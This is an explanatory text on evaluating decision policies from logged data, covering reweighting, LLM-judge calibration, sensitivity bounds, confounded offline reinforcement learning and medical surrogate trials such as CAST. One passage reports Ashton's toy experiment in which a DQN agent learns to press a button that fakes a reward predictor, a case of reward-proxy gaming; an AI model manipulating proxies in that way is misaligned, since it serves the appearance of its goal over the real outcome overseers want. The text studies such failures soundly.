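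Adding a few categories to each record can narrow that range, but collecting more records of the same kind would not. Lee and colleagues built an algorithm that splits the lumped cases where the ratios differ most. On 24 tasks from the recommendation dataset KuaiRec, allowing up to 64 categories per record narrowed the average range by a median of 93%. Some evaluations don't need the extra categories, because a comparison between two rules can be identifiable even when neither rule's value is.

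Even with perfect propensities, a log gives only the action's effect on the recorded outcome. If the company evaluates the banner before any subscriptions come up for renewal, the log may record only whether each user turned reminders on. Reweighting then gives the banner's effect on reminders, as a randomized trial would, and a rule chosen by this estimate is the best rule for raising the proxy. Linking reminders to renewals still requires a surrogate index or some other argument.

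### When the old rule never tried the action

Suppose the software had never shown the banner to occasional users. The estimate for showing it to everyone would be 240 × 1.25 / 1,000 = 30%, because the formula would count all 500 occasional users as lapsing. The log would contain no data on how many of them would renew after seeing the banner, so the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

Very small propensities cause a milder version of the problem, because a few records receive most of the total weight. Analysts measure this with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a record's weight. If 100 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is 200² / 10,100, so the 101 records are worth about as much as four equally weighted ones.

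Overlap is especially poor when the action is a piece of text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If two models would pick the same next token 99% of the time given the same text so far, they would write the same 400-token answer less than 2% of the time. So a log of one model's answers may contain almost none that the other would write.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested how much this matters. They had five systems (the "policies") each answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. Answers from one system, Llama 3.3 70B, served as the log. The other four were a copy of that system with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers.

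A cheap model, GPT-4.1 nano, acted as the judge and scored every answer, which gave the proxy. For the target, Landesberg and Narayan used scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, and called it the "oracle". Each method had to put the five systems in order of their GPT-5 scores. The results are averages over samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts, with GPT-5 labels for between 5% and 100% of them:

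| Method | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|
| Reweight logged answers | 38% |
| Reweight logged answers, with smoothed weights | 47% |
| Generate new answers, use raw judge scores | 91% |
| Generate new answers, use calibrated judge scores | 94% |
| Combine logged and new answers (doubly robust) | 94% |

Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly. Most of the improvement came from generating new answers, since even uncalibrated judge scores then ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Calibration uses the labelled answers to learn what GPT-5 score to expect for each judge score. It mattered more for estimating how good each system was, where it cut the typical error by 72%. Without calibration, the 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

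Landesberg and Narayan were surprised that the smoothed weights failed. The raw weights had an effective sample size below 1% of the log for the three systems that really differed from the logged one. Smoothing, which replaced the weights with values that mostly rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, raised it to between 82% and 95%. But effective sample size measures only how equal the weights are. If all the weights are equal, it is 100%, and the estimate is just the average score of the logged answers, whichever new system we are evaluating.

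They explain the failure with a lower bound on the error of reweighting. Choose a set of prompts and answers that are typical of the new system. Let α be the share of the new system's answers that fall in this set and β the share of the log that does. With n records, only about βn are in the set. If the score of a given answer varies with standard deviation σ, the average over those records has a standard error of σ/√(βn). Since the set makes up a share α of the new system's value, the error of the whole estimate is at least

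α × σ / √(βn)

This floor rises by a further factor of √(1 + χ²) when the two systems favour different answers within the set. With 5,000 records and β = 0.001, about five records represent nearly everything the new system does. Smoothing the weights can get below the floor only by introducing bias.

In the experiment, α was 90% by construction, but β was only between 19% and 49% for the three systems. Landesberg and Narayan stress this lack of coverage and advise against using logs alone when β is below 70%. But 0.9/√0.19 is only about 2, and they report a floor 24 to 61 times higher than for an ordinary average, so most of the increase must come from the mismatch within the set. The bound is also weak when the score for a given answer hardly varies, as with a deterministic judge, even though the log would still lack the answers that matter.

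Unreliable propensities are another possible explanation. The clone was the same system that wrote the log, so all its weights should have been 1, with an effective sample size of 100%. The measured figure was 26%, so the probabilities the software reported for each text were inaccurate. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the two problems. In their simulation with exact probabilities, β fell from over 80% for texts of 25 tokens to under 1% for texts of 400 tokens, except when the two systems were very similar. Better propensities would therefore not make the method work for long answers. It may still work for short outputs, or for a choice among a few tools.

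### Auditing the calibration

Generating new answers solves the overlap problem, but a high judge score may not mean the same thing for a new system. Landesberg and Narayan fit the calibration on the logged system's answers, as in a surrogate index, and then check it separately for each new system. They buy perhaps 50 to 200 expensive labels for the new system's answers and calculate the average of Y − f(S, X). Here Y is the score from the expensive label, and f(S, X) is the score predicted from the judge's score S and other information X, such as the answer's length. This average estimates the system's true mean score minus its predicted mean score. If it is clearly different from zero, they fit a new calibration or decline to report a score.

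The audit found no significant error for the clone, the larger model or the model with different instructions. The unhelpful system still ranked last, but it failed the audit. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers' predicted scores were on average 0.31 higher than the scores GPT-5 gave them.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. An average error of zero can hide errors that cancel, such as scores that are too high on medical questions and too low on coding questions. A small audit can also miss a moderate bias. With 100 labels whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error is about ±0.04, which may be larger than the difference between two good systems. The audit works because it collects new data on the target under the new policy, so it is a small experiment rather than an analysis of old logs.

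The "oracle" was also a language model, from the same developer as the judge. The 94% measures how well a cheap model's scores can reproduce an expensive model's ranking, and GPT-5's scores may be another proxy for what users want. Landesberg and Narayan assume that whoever uses their method has chosen an expensive measure worth optimizing.

### Ranges without assumptions

When hidden causes may have influenced the logged actions, the analyst can still use partial identification to work out how wrong the answer could be. This method, which the economist Charles Manski pioneered, can work without any assumption about why people acted as they did.

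The app's original log, as we saw, is compatible with a renewal rate anywhere from 40% to 90% with reminders on for everyone. By the same reasoning, the rate with reminders off for everyone would be between 10% and 60%. The effect of reminders is the difference:

- Lowest: 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2
- Highest: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

For a yes/no target, this range always has a width of one, because the log records only one of each user's two possible outcomes. It always includes zero, because every user might have done the same thing under either setting. Model C, in which everyone has the setting they like, lies at the lower endpoint.

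Such a range can still guide a decision, depending on what the manager wants to avoid. Compared with today's 50%, switching reminders on for everyone could lose up to 10 points or gain up to 40. Manski studied rules that minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best option. The largest regret is 10 points if she switches reminders on for everyone and 40 if she leaves them as they are, so under such a rule she would choose the first of these two options. A manager who won't risk doing worse than today would leave them as they are.

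### Limiting the strength of hidden causes

Most analysts believe that hidden causes have some influence but don't control everything. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, turns this belief into a number, Γ. It uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Let e be the probability of the logged action given the recorded context. Let e* be the probability given the context and the outcome the user would have under that action, which can differ from e because of hidden causes. The model assumes that

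1/Γ ≤ [e*/(1 − e*)] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Γ

This means that hidden causes change the odds of the action by at most a factor of Γ. Setting Γ = 1 gives unconfoundedness, and leaving Γ unlimited gives the assumption-free range again.

The correct weight for a user is 1/e*. The assumption keeps it between 1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/e − 1) × Γ. In the app's log, e is 0.5 for both settings, so each weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. At Γ = 2, the limits are 1.5 and 3.

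Now take 100 users and suppose everyone had reminders on. The log has 50 users with reminders, of whom 40 renewed and 10 lapsed. Their weights must add up to 100 because they stand for all 100 users.

1. For the lowest renewal rate, give each of the 10 who lapsed the maximum weight of 3. They stand for 30 users, which leaves 70 for those who renewed (a weight of 1.75 each, within the limits). The rate is 70%.
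2. For the highest rate, give each of the 10 the minimum weight of 1.5. They stand for 15 users, and the rate is 85%.
3. With reminders off, the numbers of renewals and lapses are swapped, so the rate is between 15% and 30%.
4. The effect is therefore at least 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 and at most 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70.

| Γ | Renewal rate, all on | Renewal rate, all off | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
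| 2 | 70% to 85% | 15% to 30% | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| 4 | 50% to 87.5% | 12.5% to 50% | 0 to 0.75 |
| No limit | 40% to 90% | 10% to 60% | −0.20 to 0.80 |

The range first reaches zero at Γ = 4. At that value, the 10 users who lapsed each have a weight of 5 and together represent 50 users, while the 40 who renewed each have a weight of 1.25 and represent the other 50. These are exactly the weights in model B, where keen users had reminders with probability 0.8 (weight 1/0.8 = 1.25) and the others with probability 0.2 (weight 1/0.2 = 5). Their odds of having a reminder were 4 and 1/4, each a factor of 4 from the even odds overall.

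So a hidden cause can explain away the whole 60-point gap only if it changes the odds of having reminders at least fourfold for some users. Even that may not be enough, because the model limits how strongly hidden causes affect the action but not how strongly they affect the target. A trait that quadruples the odds of having reminders but only slightly affects renewals could not erase the gap.

The meaning of Γ depends on the sensitivity model. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) distinguishes Tan's model from an older one by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum's compares the odds of two people with the same recorded context, whereas Tan's compares a person's odds with the average for that context. In model B, a keen user's odds are 16 times those of a user who isn't keen, so the same hidden cause has a Γ of 4 in Tan's model and 16 in Rosenbaum's.

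Analysts can combine this limit with an instrument, such as the randomly shown banner. Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026) do this in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, and apply the combination to a health insurance experiment in Oregon to strengthen conclusions about how public insurance affects emergency department visits. The data can also contradict the two sets of assumptions taken together, showing that they cannot both be true.

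### Choosing a rule that survives the worst case

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use the marginal sensitivity model to choose a decision rule. Their method compares each candidate rule with a baseline, usually the current standard, such as treating nobody. For each candidate, it finds the weights allowed by Γ that make the rule look worst compared with the baseline. It then picks the candidate whose worst case is best.

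The search is fast. For each action, the computer sorts the records from least to most favourable to the candidate, then looks for the best cutoff, giving records below it their maximum weight and records above it their minimum.

If the baseline is one of the candidates, it scores zero, so the chosen rule's worst case can't be worse than zero. Kallus and Zhou prove that the rule's true performance is then no worse than the baseline's, apart from an error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The proof requires that the true weights lie within the limits set by Γ, that every action had at least some minimum probability, and that the candidate rules aren't too complicated. It does not require identifying the action's effect. For reminders, with "off for everyone" as the baseline, the method would choose "on for everyone" at Γ = 2, where the worst case is a gain of 40 points,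 but would keep them off at Γ = 5, where the worst case is a loss of 4 points.

The bounds are wider than necessary because Kallus and Zhou divide the weights by their total instead of requiring the right total from the start, which can push some weights past their limits. In the app at Γ = 2, this gives a range for the effect of 0.33 to 0.78 instead of 0.40 to 0.70, though the range still first touches zero at Γ = 4. *Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) calls such bounds overly conservative and builds on later work by Dorn and Guo that derived exact bounds.

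Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone therapy for menopause. Observational studies had suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%, but researchers stopped the hormone arm of a large randomized trial early because heart disease had risen dangerously. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study that ran alongside the trial, then evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented bonus for treatment to represent the therapy's other benefits.

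The results depended on the size of the bonus. When it was moderate, rules that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust rules did better for some values of Γ. When treatment was almost always bad, the robust method treated hardly anyone and avoided the harm. When treatment was almost always good, the robust method did worse than the ordinary one because it guarded against the worst case and treated too few people. An analyst with only the log would not know which of these situations applied.

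### Where Γ comes from

The guarantee depends on Γ, but the log can't show how large Γ should be. A common suggestion is to leave out each recorded variable in turn and see how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone study, leaving out any variable except a few strong predictors, such as age, changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Kallus and Zhou conclude that someone who believes no hidden cause is as informative as age should guard against values of Γ up to about 1.2. They also plot how each learned rule would perform if the true Γ were larger than assumed. A rule learned with Γ = 1.14 remained safe up to a true Γ of 1.2.

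This benchmark helps only if the hidden causes resemble the recorded ones. Causes often go unrecorded because they are hard to measure, like keenness or a doctor's impression of a patient, and these may influence choices more than age does. If the manager borrowed Γ = 1.2 for the app, she would report an effect between 0.56 and 0.63, even though the true effect under model B is zero.

It is often more useful to report the Γ at which the conclusion would change. The manager can then ask people who know the users whether some trait could plausibly raise the odds of having reminders fourfold. They may disagree, but the question is concrete. If an effect's range reaches zero at Γ = 1.1, there is little to discuss, because even a weak hidden cause could explain the effect.

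### Borrowing from other logs

Another way to deal with hidden causes is to use logs from other environments that contain what the original log lacks. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, consider several datasets whose environments may each differ from the one where the new rule will operate. One dataset might contain an instrument, and another negative controls or the noisy traces of a hidden cause that proximal causal inference uses.

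Suppose the analyst wants a rule for the app in the United States, where users chose their own settings. In Canada, the app showed the banner at random. The Canadian log may help if Canadians and Americans with the same recorded context would respond alike to the same setting, even if the two countries have different mixes of users. The analyst has to state which parts of the system differ between environments and which stay the same. Liao and colleagues derive equations for bridge functions, which combine the datasets into an estimate of the effect in the new environment. Because samples are finite, they calculate a set of plausible answers and choose the rule that does best in its worst case across that set.

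This resembles Kallus and Zhou's caution, but the uncertainty has a different source. Their limit of Γ = 2 leaves a range that more data cannot narrow. When Liao and colleagues' assumptions hold, the effect is identifiable and the set of plausible answers shrinks as data accumulate. In the simplest case, the chosen rule's shortfall from the best one falls as one over the square root of the sample size.

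The method requires more assumptions, including the completeness condition from proximal causal inference. The evidence for it consists of proofs and numerical experiments. If Americans find reminders more annoying than Canadians with the same recorded context do, the method could select, with growing confidence, a rule that loses American subscribers.

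## Sequences of decisions: offline reinforcement learning with hidden confounding

A doctor treating sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, adjusts the patient's fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every few hours. Each choice affects the patient's condition when she makes the next one. *Reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with such sequences of decisions. Software learns a policy that maximizes the total reward over the sequence, usually by trying actions and observing the results. In *offline* reinforcement learning, it learns only from a log of decisions that someone else made.

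The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. Each step has a state (here, what the chart records about the patient), an action and a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *confounded* Markov decision process adds a hidden variable that affects both the action and what happens next. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians act on what they see at the bedside and hear from patients, which medical records usually leave out.

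Suppose a group of patients have identical charts, but half of them look grey. The doctor gives vasopressors to 80% of the grey patients and 20% of the others. The drug raises survival from 50% to 60% among grey patients and from 80% to 90% among the rest. Because most treated patients are grey, the log shows 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66% survival with the drug and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74% without it. Software that reads only the chart attributes the lower survival to the drug and learns to withhold it. If the doctor had mostly treated patients who looked well, the software would have overestimated the drug's benefit.

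The recorded reward is often itself a proxy. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* that designers often define the reward from recorded variables such as vital signs.

### A barometer with a button

In 2020, reinforcement learning researchers rarely discussed causality. In *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, Ashton (2020) tested whether standard algorithms would manipulate a variable that predicts reward without causing it.

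A simulated dog wants to walk in the sun. Its barometer matches the air pressure 90% of the time, and high pressure brings sun 90% of the time. The dog can go out with or without a coat, wait, or press a button that sets the next reading to high. A walk without a coat earns 8 points in the sun and −8 in the rain, while waiting or pressing loses one point. When the barometer reads high without a press, the chance of sun is 82%, so leaving without a coat earns about 5.1 points on average. After a press, sun and rain are equally likely, so the average is zero. The best strategy is to wait for a high reading without pressing the button.

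Ashton trained two algorithms ten times each with the pressure hidden. A2C is *on-policy*, so it learns only from experience gathered under its current policy. It learned to wait in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. DQN is *off-policy*, so it can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another. It learned to press the button in all ten runs and averaged 2.05 points. When the pressure was visible, DQN learned to wait every time.

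Ashton hypothesizes that DQN's mistake comes from how it stores past steps. It relearns from random batches of these steps, but the stored records don't include the previous action, so DQN can't distinguish high readings that reflect the weather from those caused by pressing. Sunny walks after the first kind raise the estimated value of both. Pressing then looks better than waiting because it always produces a high reading, whereas waiting does so only half the time. Adding the previous action to the recorded state would let the algorithm distinguish the two kinds of reading.

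This is a small experiment on a toy problem, and both algorithms could act in the simulated world, so it doesn't test learning from a fixed log. Later work focuses on logs. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that standard models assume there is no confounding because they take the viewpoint of a learner that chooses its own actions. In a log, someone else chose the actions, often using what *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) calls privileged information. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025) call the usual ways of learning a model of the environment from such a log "fundamentally inconsistent", meaning that they wouldn't arrive at the right model even with unlimited data.

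### How small biases multiply

To evaluate a new policy over 20 decisions by reweighting, we multiply 20 weights, so their errors multiply too. Suppose a hidden cause raises the odds of a rare action by a factor of 1.2 at each step, which takes its probability from 1% to about 1.2%. A run of 20 such actions is then 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as likely when the cause is present.

The ratio is smaller for common actions but can still mislead. In a toy example by Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden fair coin determines whether a patient recovers, and treatment does nothing. With an odds factor of 1.2, doctors choose treatment at each decision 52.3% of the time for patients who will recover and 47.7% of the time for the others. This difference is hardly noticeable in a single decision. But among patients treated 20 times in a row, those who recover outnumber the others by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about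 six. An analyst with unlimited data would conclude that 86% of patients recover if always treated and 14% if never treated, when the true figure for both is 50%.

The bias can grow more slowly than this. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, analyse a simple linear system with new hidden causes at each step. If each state's influence on later ones fades, the worst-case bias grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. This bound grows with the square of the number of steps if the influence stays constant, and exponentially if the influence grows.

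### Fresh and lasting hidden causes

Kausik and colleagues map what a log can determine when each of H steps is worth between zero and one point. The answer depends on how long the hidden cause lasts and, for fresh causes, on how strongly it affects the logged actions (the Γ of the marginal sensitivity model):

| Hidden cause | What the log can determine |
|---|---|
| Drawn afresh at each step, no limit on Γ | Two models with the same log can differ by almost all H points |
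| Drawn afresh, with Γ = 1 + ε | A range; models with the same log can still differ by an amount proportional to εH |
| Depends on earlier events | No general guarantee; a standard method can fail badly even if the logged actions ignored the hidden cause |
| Fixed for the whole sequence | The exact value, under further conditions |

Two hospitals can illustrate the impossibility proof. At each check, a patient either has or lacks a hidden sign that the drug will help. Until the next check, treated patients always do well if they have the sign and badly if they don't. Untreated patients do well half the time.

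In the first hospital, 40% of patients have the sign at any check, and doctors treat 60% of those with it and 40% of those without it. In the second, 60% have the sign, and doctors treat 40% of those with it and 60% of those without it. In both hospitals, 24% of all patients have the sign and are treated, and another 24% lack it and are treated. In both logs, treated patients therefore do well half the time, just like untreated ones. But treating everyone at each of 20 checks would give patients an average of 8 good periods in the first hospital and 12 in the second. The hidden sign changes the odds of treatment by a factor of no more than about 1.6, and no amount of data could show which hospital a log came from.

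Lasting causes create a different problem for *fitted Q-evaluation*, the standard method for estimating a policy's value from a log. The method starts at the last step and works backwards, scoring each action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the state it leads to. It assumes that patients in the same recorded state have the same prospects however they got there.

Suppose half the patients are hardy and will survive, and the rest are frail and will die. A coin toss decides who gets a drug that stabilizes anyone's vital signs. Without the drug, only hardy patients become stable. Of 100 patients, 75 become stable and 50 of those are hardy, so the method estimates that a stable patient has a two-thirds chance of surviving. It then predicts that two thirds of patients would survive if everyone got the drug. Only half would, because the drug stabilizes frail patients' vital signs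 without saving them.

No patient's hidden condition influenced the treatment here, so confounded actions can't explain the error. Ashton's dog had the same problem, with a forced high reading in place of stable vital signs. Kausik and colleagues prove that such errors can be almost as large as the whole range of possible values, though only for fitted Q-evaluation and methods whose estimates are even lower. In the coin-toss example, comparing whole histories gives the right answer, since 25 of the 50 treated patients survived.

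A hidden cause that never changes can be easier to handle because it leaves evidence at every step. If diabetes affects how a patient responds to treatment, a long enough record may reveal who has it. Kausik and colleagues sort the histories into clusters, evaluate the policy in each and average the results, weighted by cluster size. The method requires long histories, hidden types that respond differently enough in situations the log covers, and overlap between the old and new policies. They tested it on a sepsis simulator with up to 60 steps, hiding each patient's diabetes status. The method clearly beat those that ignored the hidden condition, though the results depended on the choice of clustering algorithm.

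### When only one decision is confounded

Sometimes an expert makes one judgement using unrecorded information, and staff then follow a protocol. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of antibiotics for sepsis. Undiagnosed heart failure may delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the first dose, and may also make death more likely. If later decisions depend only on recorded measurements, the hidden bias enters once instead of multiplying across decisions.

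Namkoong and colleagues tested their bound in a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions, where patients scored +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for dying. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics on arrival to 69% of patients with better hidden prospects and 31% of the others, which corresponds to Γ = 5 in Rosenbaum's version. Immediate antibiotics were better in the simulator. With a crude bound, which multiplies each death by Γ and divides each recovery by it, an analyst could confirm this only by assuming that Γ was below 1.75. Namkoong and colleagues' bound also requires the corrected probabilities to add up to one, and with it the analyst could confirm the benefit for values of Γ up to 5.6.

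A second simulation compared two ways of helping minimally verbal autistic children communicate. One gave every child a speech-generating device from the start. The other began with language therapy and added the device after 12 weeks for children who were progressing slowly. Clinicians gave the device to the children they expected to benefit most. In one version of the simulation, the second plan was worse, but ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked it higher. Under the new bound, confounding with Γ = 2 could account for its whole apparent advantage. In another version, the second plan was better, and the bound confirmed this for Γ up to 4.2.

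Researchers program the hidden cause in a simulator, so they know the true answer. They can check that a method works when its assumption holds and see how badly other methods fail, but a simulator can't show whether the assumption holds in a real hospital. In intensive care, for instance, unrecorded reasons also affect late decisions. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) describes how doctors often withdraw vasopressors from dying patients who are moving to comfort care. The widely used MIMIC-III database of intensive care records doesn't label these transitions, so an analyst who assumed that only the first decision was confounded would mistake them for ordinary treatment.

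### Bounds over many decisions

If hidden causes can affect every decision, limiting each weight separately and multiplying the limits soon gives a range too wide to be useful. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this for policies that run indefinitely by working with the share of time the system spends in each state in the long run. These shares must balance, because the system has to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The method searches over all the shares that satisfy this condition and are compatible with both the log and Γ. Every value in the resulting range is possible under the assumptions, so narrowing the range requires further assumptions.

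The method requires that past actions don't influence the hidden cause, which must be fixed at the start, redrawn at each step, or a mixture of the two. In a simulated random walk with a true value of 1.5 and a true Γ of 3, the range at Γ = 3 contained the true value in every version Kallus and Zhou tried. The search is hard to compute with more than a small number of states. They recommend using the results to guide further data collection or a randomized trial, not to replace them.

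Bruns-Smith and Zhou handle larger problems by assuming that hidden causes arise afresh at each step. They modify fitted Q-iteration, which works backwards like fitted Q-evaluation but chooses the best action at each step. Their version replaces the average outcome of each action with a worst case:

α × (average outcome) + (1 − α) × (average of the worst 1/(1 + Γ) of outcomes)

Here α = e + (1 − e)/Γ, where e is the probability of the action given the recorded state. For reminders in the original app log, e = 0.5 and Γ = 2, so α = 0.75. Of the users with reminders, 80% renewed, but only 40% of the worst third did. The worst case is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, the same lower limit we found by adjusting the weights directly. With several decisions, the worst case for one step becomes part of the outcome for the step before.

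The assumption about fresh causes is partly testable, unlike Γ, because it implies that earlier records don't help predict the next recorded state once the current recorded state and action are known.

The choice of bound can matter a great deal, as Kausik and colleagues found in a gridworld, a small simulated board that an agent crosses square by square. They used a four-by-four board with eight steps and compared bounds for values of Γ from 1 to 50. Ignoring confounding gave an estimate of at most −0.7, and a crude bound based on that estimate fell by a further 3.2 for every 0.1 added to Γ. Searching for the worst environment compatible with the log gave lower bounds that were much higher, and at least as tight as those of the best earlier method from all 16 squares.

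Bruns-Smith and Zhou's simulations test whether software can calculate the worst case accurately. In a simulation with 25 recorded variables and 5,000 observations, a basic version of their algorithm chose the wrong action 8.2% of the time at Γ = 15. A version that corrects for errors in estimating the worst outcomes was wrong 0.004% of the time. With 100 variables and 600 observations, the two versions were wrong 48% and 30% of the time, and even the ordinary algorithm, which makes no allowance for confounding, was wrong 28% of the time. Bruns-Smith and Zhou state that these simulations don't test whether the sensitivity model suits real data.

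They also applied the method to the real sepsis records in MIMIC-III, scoring +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration produced a policy with a strongly positive estimated value for most patients. At Γ = 2, that policy's average worst-case value was slightly negative, so it might do more harm than good. The robust policy's average worst-case value was positive at Γ = 2, but at Γ = 3 its worst-case value was negative for most patients. As Γ rose from 1 to 2.5, the robust policy left many more patients untreated and gave both fluids and vasopressors to more than ten times as many. Since nobody tried either policy on patients, we can't tell from the data whether these changes would have helped.

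*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an evaluation when such a range is narrow and collecting data that resolve the confounding when the range is wide. But a narrow range is reassuring only if Γ is large enough.

Wide ranges can still speed up an experiment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou use the upper limits from a confounded log to rule out unpromising actions before a learner starts exploring. In their preliminary simulations, this improved on learning from scratch, whereas a learner that used the log but ignored the confounding did much worse than one that had no log.

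### Stand-ins and instruments at every step

To get a single answer instead of a range, the analyst needs either extra information about the hidden cause or a source of outside variation in the actions. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) uses the recorded states and actions as stand-ins for the hidden cause. Its example is an app that tells people with type 1 diabetes when to inject insulin. Existing records contain glucose levels and injections but not meals or exercise, which affect both. After a meal, glucose jumps and the person injects, so the records contain traces of the meal.

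Given a model of how meals produce these traces, the method calculates how likely a meal was at each step and weights the records so that meals no longer distort the comparison. Bennett and colleagues take that model as given and assume that hidden events are independent from one step to the next. Meals aren't quite independent, since someone who has just had lunch is unlikely to eat again soon, but Bennett and colleagues also derive limits on the error when the dependence is slight. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos instead adapt proximal causal inference to sequences, which requires stand-ins that vary enough to distinguish the hidden conditions.

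*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) uses instruments. For example, the hospital's software could choose at random whether to suggest vasopressors to the doctor. It would have to do this before every decision, because randomizing once on admission would not be enough. The paper also assumes that a hidden cause affects the immediate reward but not future rewards or future hidden causes. Greyness probably violates this, because a patient who looks grey at noon is likely to look grey at four o'clock and to be in worse health the next day. Fu and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data that imitate the records of kidney transplant patients.

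In 2026, Liao and colleagues extended their method of combining logs from several environments to sequences of decisions. Different logs can supply evidence about the rewards and about how states change. The version they can compute assumes that state changes follow normal distributions and that linear models describe the relevant quantities.

### Pessimism about rare actions

The usual safeguard in offline reinforcement learning is *pessimism*. If an action appears only three times in a log and all three patients happened to survive, a learner that picks the action with the highest average outcome will choose it. A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of error from each estimate, so it chooses an action only if the log contains many good results for it.

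This doesn't correct confounding in common actions. Suppose the log of grey and other patients contains 5,000 treated and 5,000 untreated cases. The margins of error are about 1.3 points, so the pessimistic estimates are roughly 65% survival with the drug and 73% without it. The learner still withholds a drug that would raise survival by ten points. More data would shrink the margins but wouldn't remove the confounding.

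Fu and colleagues therefore treat confounding and poor coverage as separate problems, and use the instrument to handle confounding and pessimism to handle poor coverage. Robust bounds are pessimistic in another sense, since they guard against hidden causes of a given strength.

Ren and Liao's study of MIMIC-III suggests what can happen when a learner copies common decisions. Guidelines recommend stepping up treatment when lactate, a sign of poor circulation, rises. In the log, very high lactate often coincides with the move to comfort care and lower doses. Ren and Liao trained one model to imitate the doctors, then changed only the lactate value in patients' records, testing 15 levels. The model cut treatment by about 15% as lactate rose to moderate and high levels, then partly restored it at extreme levels. Comfort care is a plausible explanation, but the missing labels make it hard to confirm.

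A second model increased treatment steadily, by about 10%. It used conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the log. But the model also ignored past doses and gave less weight to common decisions, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. The test also measured agreement with guidelines, not survival. The imitator did better on standard evaluation, predicting doctors' doses more accurately and having a slightly higher value under fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 against 63.4).

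## Medical markers checked by drug trials

Nobody has tried those sepsis policies on patients, but randomized trials have directly tested many simpler medical proxies. A blood test or heart recording predicts illness in observational data, a company develops a drug that changes the measurement, and a trial shows what happens to the people who take the drug.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra, early beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the mid-1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would save lives.

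Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient, and the trial randomized only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. The link from action to proxy was therefore settled in advance. In the main comparison, 1,498 patients received encainide, flecainide or a placebo. After an average of ten months, according to Journal Watch (1991), the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs:

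| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The investigators stopped both drugs. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* describes how a follow-up trial of moricizine also ended early because of excess deaths.

This trial is an example of the surrogate paradox. A damaged heart probably causes both extra beats and sudden death, so suppressing the beats does not repair the damage. The drugs also harmed patients in some way that did not involve the proxy. Non-fatal heart problems were about equally common in both groups, which suggests that the drugs made these problems harder to survive, but the investigators could not identify the mechanism.

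A log of untreated patients contains no information about that route. But doctors already had safety data from 1980 and 1985 linking flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. Those data could not show whether the harm would outweigh the expected benefit, so the trial was needed.

The trial's result also has a limited range, because the trial enrolled only people between six days and two years after a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too readily to patients with quite different heart conditions.

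### Raising HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL, or "good", cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) combined cohort studies, which follow people over time without assigning them treatment, and found that each additional standard deviation of HDL was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack.

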